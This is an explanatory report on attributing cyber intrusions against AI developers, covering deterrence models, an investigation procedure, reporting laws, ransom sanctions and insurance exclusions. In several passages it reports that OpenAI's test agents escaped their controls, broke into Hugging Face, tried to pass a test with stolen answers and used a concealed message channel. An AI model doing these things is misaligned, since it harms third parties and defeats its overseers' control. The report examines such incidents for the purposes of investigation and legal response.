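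Retaliating against the guilty attacker gives the defender a benefit y, which lies between 0 and 1. Retaliating against an innocent one gives it y − 1, which is a loss. If the defender puts the chance that a suspect is guilty at β, retaliation pays on average when

y − (1 − β) > 0, or β > 1 − y.

A defender with a y of 0.25 therefore retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure. Naming a state involves the same kind of threshold.

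The main result is that attackers affect one another even if they never communicate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B are the only suspects and attack equally often. After an attack, the defender finds evidence that is twice as likely if B did it as if A did. B is then 67% likely to be guilty, and a defender with a threshold of 60% retaliates against B. If A starts to attack four times as often as B, the same evidence makes A 67% likely to be guilty, so the defender retaliates against A even when B attacked. B then has less to fear and attacks more often too.

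Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less and some may attack more. They describe the others as hiding behind the aggressive one. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country whose first instinct is to retaliate against Russia and China lets North Korea and Iran act with impunity. The model also predicts that false flags will tend to imitate attackers who are aggressive and easy to identify. The GRU's imitation of Lazarus in the Olympics attack fits this prediction, though one case is weak support.

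Better evidence can weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, North Korea is the only possible attacker. The defender sees suspicious traffic after 75% of attacks, and 25% of the time when there is no attack. North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in 25% of attacks. When the traffic appears without the code, the defender now has more reason to think it is a false alarm, so it retaliates less often. North Korea responds by attacking at 33% of its opportunities. Other improvements always help, including fewer false alarms and better detection of attacks whose source is clear.

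The defender does best if it can commit in advance to a rule for retaliation. The rule should be tougher when the evidence is strong, but not necessarily when it is weak. In another example, a defender without such a rule retaliates half the time after either moderate or strong evidence, and its opponent attacks at every opportunity. With the best rule, the defender never retaliates after moderate evidence but does so 75% of the time after strong evidence, and the opponent attacks at only a quarter of opportunities. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an article by the same three researchers, draws on this result to advise retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not.

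The most useful lesson for an AI developer is to avoid blaming the most common suspect for every ambiguous intrusion. If developers routinely blamed China for attempts to steal their models, another country could steal them with less risk of being blamed.

But the model is of little use for understanding early attribution, because it leaves out time. The defender gets one signal and acts on it, and cannot wait a month for a better one. The model also assumes that the defender knows how reliable its evidence is and correctly anticipates how often each suspect attacks, which no real investigator does. Finally, it assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty, but real governments often prefer to avoid a confrontation.

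A company cannot impose sanctions, so naming a state as the attacker deters that state only if governments or others respond. The threat of retaliation does not deter an AI agent that has escaped from a test, although it might make the agent's developer more careful.

Baliga and colleagues illustrate their argument with real cases but do not test it on data, and some of the cases fit it loosely. For example, they write that investigators first attributed the Democratic National Committee break-in to a lone Romanian hacker. In fact, CrowdStrike blamed Russia before the supposed hacker appeared.

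### Speaking early or waiting

The strongest reason to speak early is that the same attacker may be inside other companies. A warning with indicators of compromise usually serves this purpose without naming the attacker. Hugging Face's announcement in July 2026 named nobody and still led to the correct attribution within days. A name can help, because a company that expects a spy will search more deeply than one that expects a thief. But if a 1% chance of a state attacker justifies a deeper search, "we cannot rule out a state" is enough reason to start one.

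The other common reason for naming an attacker is deterrence. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung compared 164 official attributions by Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States. It says governments name other states for reasons that include discouraging similar attacks and making clear that the behaviour is unacceptable. These are governments' hopes, and they do not show that naming works. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) found that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate, but an AI developer has no such ability.

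Silence is also risky, because someone else may be the first to say who was responsible, as the hackers' collective was after the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). JLR could have reduced the confusion without naming anyone by saying that it had not confirmed the collective's claim.

Waiting to name the attacker is most justified when decisive evidence will soon arrive, as it did in the Change Healthcare case. Naming a state can also provoke it to retaliate, and can alert an attacker who is still in the network.

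The threshold of 91% applies when the choice is between naming a state now and never naming it. Suppose instead that a hosting company will hand over records in a month that will settle the question, and that publishing a correct name a month late means a loss of 0.5 units. For investigators who are 92% sure, the expected loss is 20 × 0.08, or 1.6 units, if they name the state now, and 0.5 × 0.92, or 0.46 units, if they wait. They should wait, even though they are above the threshold. With these losses, they should name the state immediately only if they are at least 98% sure.

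If no further evidence is likely to arrive, waiting gains nothing, so a developer should either publish the suspected attacker's name and the reasons for suspecting them or say that it does not expect to identify the attacker. Otherwise a temporary silence can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

A developer can warn others about an intrusion before it knows who was responsible. In the first days, it can publish what happened, the indicators of compromise, and the fact that it has not identified the attacker. Waiting to name a suspect also protects the investigation, because staff who have publicly blamed one suspect will find it harder to take others seriously.

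### A procedure

Suppose a developer finds that somebody used an engineer's login at night to access the servers that hold its model weights. On the first day, before anyone becomes attached to a theory, the response team should write down every plausible explanation, with a rough probability for each and the evidence that would count against it.

| Hypothesis | Day 1 | What would count against it |
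|---|---|---|
| Criminals or a lone hacker | 35% | The intruder ignores everything that is easy to sell |
| A state, working from outside | 20% | The intruder tries to sell access or extort money |
| An employee or contractor | 15% | Device and building records rule out everyone with access |
| The developer's own models | 10% | No agent was running that could have reached the login |
| Authorised work that looks like an intrusion | 15% | The engineer denies it and no scheduled job matches |
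| Something else | 5% | |

The last row gives suspects that nobody has thought of a starting probability above zero. An ordinary explanation also belongs on the list, since the Illinois case had one that a single phone call would have revealed.

AI developers have particular reason to include insiders among the possible attackers. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic warned in a stock-market filing that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it, and that state-backed actors or competitors could pressure its staff. The company has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its employees. An insider may also be a state's agent, and the team should add a separate row for that possibility if it would change what they do. Anyone who could be the insider should have no part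 in the investigation.

The developer should include its own models among the possible sources of the intrusion, even if it believes it has isolated them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them. To check whether a model was responsible, the team can compare the times, credentials and servers in the intrusion with the records of every agent that was running. It should not rely only on the same models to search those records.

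As evidence comes in, the team should judge each level of the attribution on its own and keep probability separate from confidence. After two weeks, its summary might look like this.

| Question | Judgement | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Almost certainly a rented server | High; the developer's logs and the hosting company's agree |
| Which threat cluster? | Likely one that has attacked two other AI companies | Moderate; the tools match, but others could have them |
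| Which person? | Unknown | None |
| Who is responsible? | Roughly even chance of a state | Low; the only evidence is the choice of target |

With this summary, the developer could safely publish the server's address and tell the two other companies about the match. It should investigate whether a state was behind the intrusion, without naming one.

The team should also set dates to review its conclusions, for instance after a week, a month, six months and a year, and keep to them even if nothing seems to have changed. At each review, someone outside the team should argue for the best alternative to the leading suspect and ask which records nobody has checked. The team should then record new probabilities and keep the old ones. After a few years, the developer could compare its early answers with its later ones and learn how reliable its first-week judgements are.

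A developer that no longer believes an attribution it published should add a dated correction where the attribution first appeared and leave the original wording visible. It should explain in the correction what new evidence changed its judgement, and whether it now blames somebody else, has changed only a detail, or no longer knows who was responsible. It should also contact the authorities and peers that received the original attribution, since they may still be blocking, investigating or accusing the wrong party.

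## Reporting, payment and insurance when the attacker is unknown

Most legal duties to report an intrusion apply whether or not the victim knows who was responsible. Paying a ransom is harder when the attacker is unknown, because American law prohibits payments to certain groups and countries. An insurer may also refuse a claim if the attacker worked for a state. An AI developer may therefore have to report within days that it cannot identify the attacker, and still have to judge who the attacker is likely to be before it answers a ransom demand.

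### What each reporting rule asks for

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model from a publicly traded American developer, and nobody is hurt. Five sets of rules might apply.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Must the report name a culprit? | Does it reach an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days | No | Yes, if the loss is material |
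| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer has reason to believe that such an incident occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No | Yes |
| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious security breach | Five days | No | Probably, if the developer plans to release it in the EU |
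| US critical-infrastructure law, once its final rule applies | The victim has reason to believe that a serious incident occurred, or pays a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying | Only if the victim has a well-founded suspect | Yes |

In this example, the developer would probably have to report the theft under the securities rule and the EU code, but not under either state law.

### The securities rule

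A listed American company must file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule has mattered to Anthropic since its shares were listed on 19 November 2026. A company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, and it may not delay the filing because an investigation is unfinished, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule, it gave the example of an intruder who reaches a company's "crown jewels", as JD Supra recounts. The company may then know enough to call the incident material before it has all the facts. An AI developer's crown jewels would surely include the weights of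 its best model.

The notice must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely impact on the company. It does not have to cover who was responsible, so UnitedHealth chose to say in the Change Healthcare filing that it suspected a state. A company must amend its notice when it learns required information that it did not know at first. A company that never named a suspect does not have to amend its notice just because it later identifies one.

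Who the attacker is can still affect whether an incident is material. Investors would probably worry more if a competitor had a copy of the weights than if a teenager did. But the developer has to judge materiality before it knows who the attacker is, by considering who it could be.

The US Attorney General can allow a company to delay public disclosure by up to 30 days, with possible extensions, after finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The test is about the effects of disclosure, so a developer doesn't need to prove that a state broke in. A well-supported suspicion that a state was responsible might help persuade the Justice Department, and the developer can explain it privately.

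If a developer has not decided whether an incident is material, it can disclose the incident voluntarily under a different heading of the same form. An SEC official encouraged this in May 2024, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, counted 41 companies that had disclosed new incidents since April 2024, and 26 of them used the voluntary heading.

Banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw the incident rule. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade body, joined others in asking the SEC to stop requiring the related annual disclosures as well.

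### State laws on frontier AI

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and a law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 use the same definition.

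The required report is short. It gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later. In New York, a developer that reports an incident can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

Both laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so they cover models that the developer has not released. The New York law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

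The other kinds of critical safety incident all involve something a model did, such as causing an injury after its developer lost control of it. A developer cannot recognise such an incident until it knows that its own model was involved, so here the duty to report does in practice start only after a partial attribution. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, but OpenAI did not match the stolen credentials until 20 July. If the intrusion was reportable in California, the 15-day reporting period arguably started only on 20 July, which would mean that a developer that is slow to suspect its own models gets a later deadline.

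Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the intrusion was reportable. It caused no injuries and far less than a billion dollars in damage, so the only remaining provision was one about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two of that provision's three conditions were arguably met.

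- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents got past restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, though they may simply have used every means available.
- It must have done so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but had not planned an attack on a real company.
- The behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This was the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was small and nobody was hurt.

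They wrote this before OpenAI disclosed its agents' message channel. That disclosure makes deception somewhat easier to argue but does little to show that the third condition is met. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* likewise reports that California's rules did not cover the incident and that OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive without an investigation, which the report is meant to start. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. To keep the burden low, they suggest that developers first send a simple notice, then add details after dealing with the emergency. This would suit early attribution because a developer could meet a deadline without settling on an explanation.

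Congress may replace the state laws. A House draft in June 2026 would have suspended them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden them, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections, although the new Congress could still pass a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

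### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets fixed deadlines for these reports. A provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured. Such breaches include the copying of model weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself. If a model's involvement seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider has two days to report it.

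According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report must include approximate dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The provider reports what it knows and records what is missing. It then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report includes a root cause analysis, but a provider can explain how an intruder got in without knowing who it was. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

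Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The duty in the AI Act also binds providers that did not sign. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

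The code covers a model's whole life, including before release, but the AI Act generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. So it is unclear whether a provider would have to report the theft of a research prototype it never meant to release, like the one that drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, found the code's criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear in general.

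### Critical infrastructure in the United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires a victim to report a serious incident to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The victim must include any identifying information it has about anyone it reasonably believes was responsible, but can leave this out if it has no suspect. It must also send an update when it learns something substantially new, which would include the name of a culprit.

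These duties apply only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its original deadline of October 2025 and then aimed for May 2026, so a developer should check the rule's current status. CISA's 2024 proposal would require most companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology, to report incidents that seriously harm their systems or cause a serious loss of confidentiality. A large theft of model weights would probably qualify, whether or not the model had been released.

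### Paying an extortionist

If the intruder demands $20 million not to publish the weights, the developer has to judge who is asking. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces American sanctions, can impose civil penalties under strict liability, so a company can be liable for paying a sanctioned party even if it did not know, and had no reason to know, whom it was paying. OFAC repeated this in a 2021 advisory on ransomware, where it also warned insurers, banks and negotiators who help victims pay. The maximum civil penalty can be twice the value of the payment.

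OFAC has sanctioned the Moscow gang Evil Corp and the North Korean group Lazarus. Most payments to people in North Korea or Iran are also illegal, even if the recipient is not on a sanctions list. The name on a ransom note doesn't reliably show whether a payment is legal, because it may identify only the ransomware's supplier, as it did at Change Healthcare. Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers connected to Evil Corp had begun to use LockBit, another gang's ransomware, probably because victims would not pay a sanctioned group.

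A developer can compare the payment address and the attacker's tools with those of known groups, but finding no match does not rule out a sanctioned recipient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the extortionist is sanctioned, and that the check would miss 60% of sanctioned extortionists, since they have the most reason to hide. If the check finds no match, the chance is still 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.90), or about 6%. The developer could ignore that chance in a press release, where it would not name a sanctioned group, but if it paid, it would be taking a 6% risk of breaking the law.

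OFAC can license a payment in advance, but its policy is to presume denial. If the recipient later turns out to be sanctioned, OFAC treats a prompt and complete report to law enforcement as a significant mitigating factor. So a developer that might pay has another reason to call the FBI on the first day, before it knows who the attacker is.

Payment is also a particularly bad bargain when the attacker has stolen weights, because the developer could not check that the attacker had deleted every copy. A victim of ordinary ransomware can at least see whether the key it paid for works. After the Change Healthcare payment, the affiliate still claimed to hold the data. If the extortionist is a state's hacker who wants extra income, the state may keep the weights even if the developer pays.

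### Merck and the war exclusion

Insurance policies have long excluded losses caused by war. The American drug maker Merck lost about $1.4 billion to NotPetya, a destructive program that the GRU disguised as ransomware. Merck's property policies excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents, and its insurers refused to pay because the attack had been attributed to Russia.

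Merck sued its insurers in New Jersey and won in December 2021. The judge found that the insurers had kept the same wording for years although they knew states carried out cyberattacks, so Merck could reasonably expect the war exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion did not cover an attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software, whether or not a government was behind it. About $700 million was still in dispute, and the parties settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

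The courts therefore never had to decide whether the British and American attributions to Russia were correct. Merck won because the exclusion did not cover the attack either way. A company with a newer policy may not be able to make the same argument.

### The Lloyd's exclusions

In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, set new requirements for its members' cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023. The policies had to exclude, at a minimum, losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. They also had to set out a robust basis for attributing an attack to a state.

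A theft of model weights would rarely meet that minimum test, since the country would go on functioning. But insurers may exclude more. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, has published several model clauses, the strictest of which excludes every loss from a state's "cyber operation". In the 2023 versions, that term includes copying information from a computer system. A developer with that clause could lose its cover for stolen weights if the thief worked for a state.

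The definition also requires that the state carried out, directed or controlled the operation. A state that only tolerated or encouraged the hackers, in the terms of Healey's scale, would not meet this requirement. If Russian criminals shut down Jaguar Land Rover and the Russian government only failed to stop them, the attack would not count as a cyber operation under the definition. An insurer therefore has to prove the state's role, which is usually the part of an attribution with the weakest evidence.

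The association has changed its test for attribution. Its 2021 clauses gave most weight to whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and did not have to pay. Governments took more than seven months to blame Russia for NotPetya, so a victim could have waited months for payment under these clauses. One set of the 2023 clauses requires both sides to consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available, which may include a government's attribution. Another set has no attribution test and leaves the question to the ordinary rules of evidence. In both sets, the insurer still has to prove that the exclusion applies.

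### How a victim's own words can count against it

American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. If a developer announces on the second day that it suspects "a nation-state actor", as UnitedHealth did, and later claims on a policy with the strictest clause, the insurer can quote the announcement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technical evidence gives a 40% chance that a state directed the theft. The insurer has to show that this is more likely than not, so it would lose. But a judge may assume that the developer knew more than it published, and treat its announcement as twice as probable if a state was responsible as if one was not. The odds would then double from 0.67 (0.40 ÷ 0.60) to 1.33, which is a probability of 57%, and the insurer would win.

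If the developer's staff were only guessing from the same technical evidence, the judge has counted that evidence twice, and the announcement should have had no effect. To explain this, the developer would have to argue that its own public statement had no value as evidence. The first version stays on the record even if the developer corrects it, but a correction helps, especially one made before the dispute.

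An insurer may also obtain the developer's internal documents. A table dated to the first day that puts the chance of a state being responsible at 20%, and lists the alternatives, would probably help the developer, because it shows that investigators thought a state was probably not responsible. An email in which someone calls the intruder "the Chinese" as shorthand could do a lot of damage.

Insurance also gives victims a reason to blame criminals, because a company whose policy broadly excludes state-backed attacks does better financially if the thief is a gang. A company worried about its reputation may instead prefer to blame a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders seldom know what a victim's policy covers, so they cannot easily tell whether its first account might be biased towards blaming criminals or a state.

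### Wording a first notice

A first notice should remain true whether the attacker turns out to be a spy, a thief, an employee or one of the developer's own AI agents. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July nearly met this standard. The company named nobody, so it had no accusation to withdraw when OpenAI came forward. But according to KQED, it also wrote that the intrusion matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". Most readers would have pictured a criminal with an AI tool, not a company testing its own models.

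For the developer whose engineer's login somebody or something used at night, a notice might read:

> On 3 March we detected unauthorised use of an employee's login on servers that hold AI model weights. We disabled the login that day and are replacing every credential those servers accepted. At least 40 gigabytes of data left the servers between 1 and 3 March. We do not yet know what the data contained. We do not know who or what was responsible, and have not ruled out an outside attacker, an employee or one of our own AI systems. We have informed law enforcement and are publishing the address that received the data. We will update this notice by 17 March.

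"Unauthorised use" fits every suspect, while "hackers" would exclude an employee and "a malicious actor" would exclude an AI agent looking for test answers. The notice does not call the intrusion sophisticated, because many readers take that word to mean that a state was responsible, and an insurer could quote it. It also does not say there is "no evidence" that anyone copied the weights, which would be true but misleading before investigators have checked the logs. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

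The developer can use the same text for most recipients and add what each one needs. The SEC filing needs a sentence on the likely effect on the business, and the EU report needs the chain of events and a list of the information still missing. If investigators have a suspect, they can tell the FBI in confidence, with a probability and the reasons for it, without changing the public notice.
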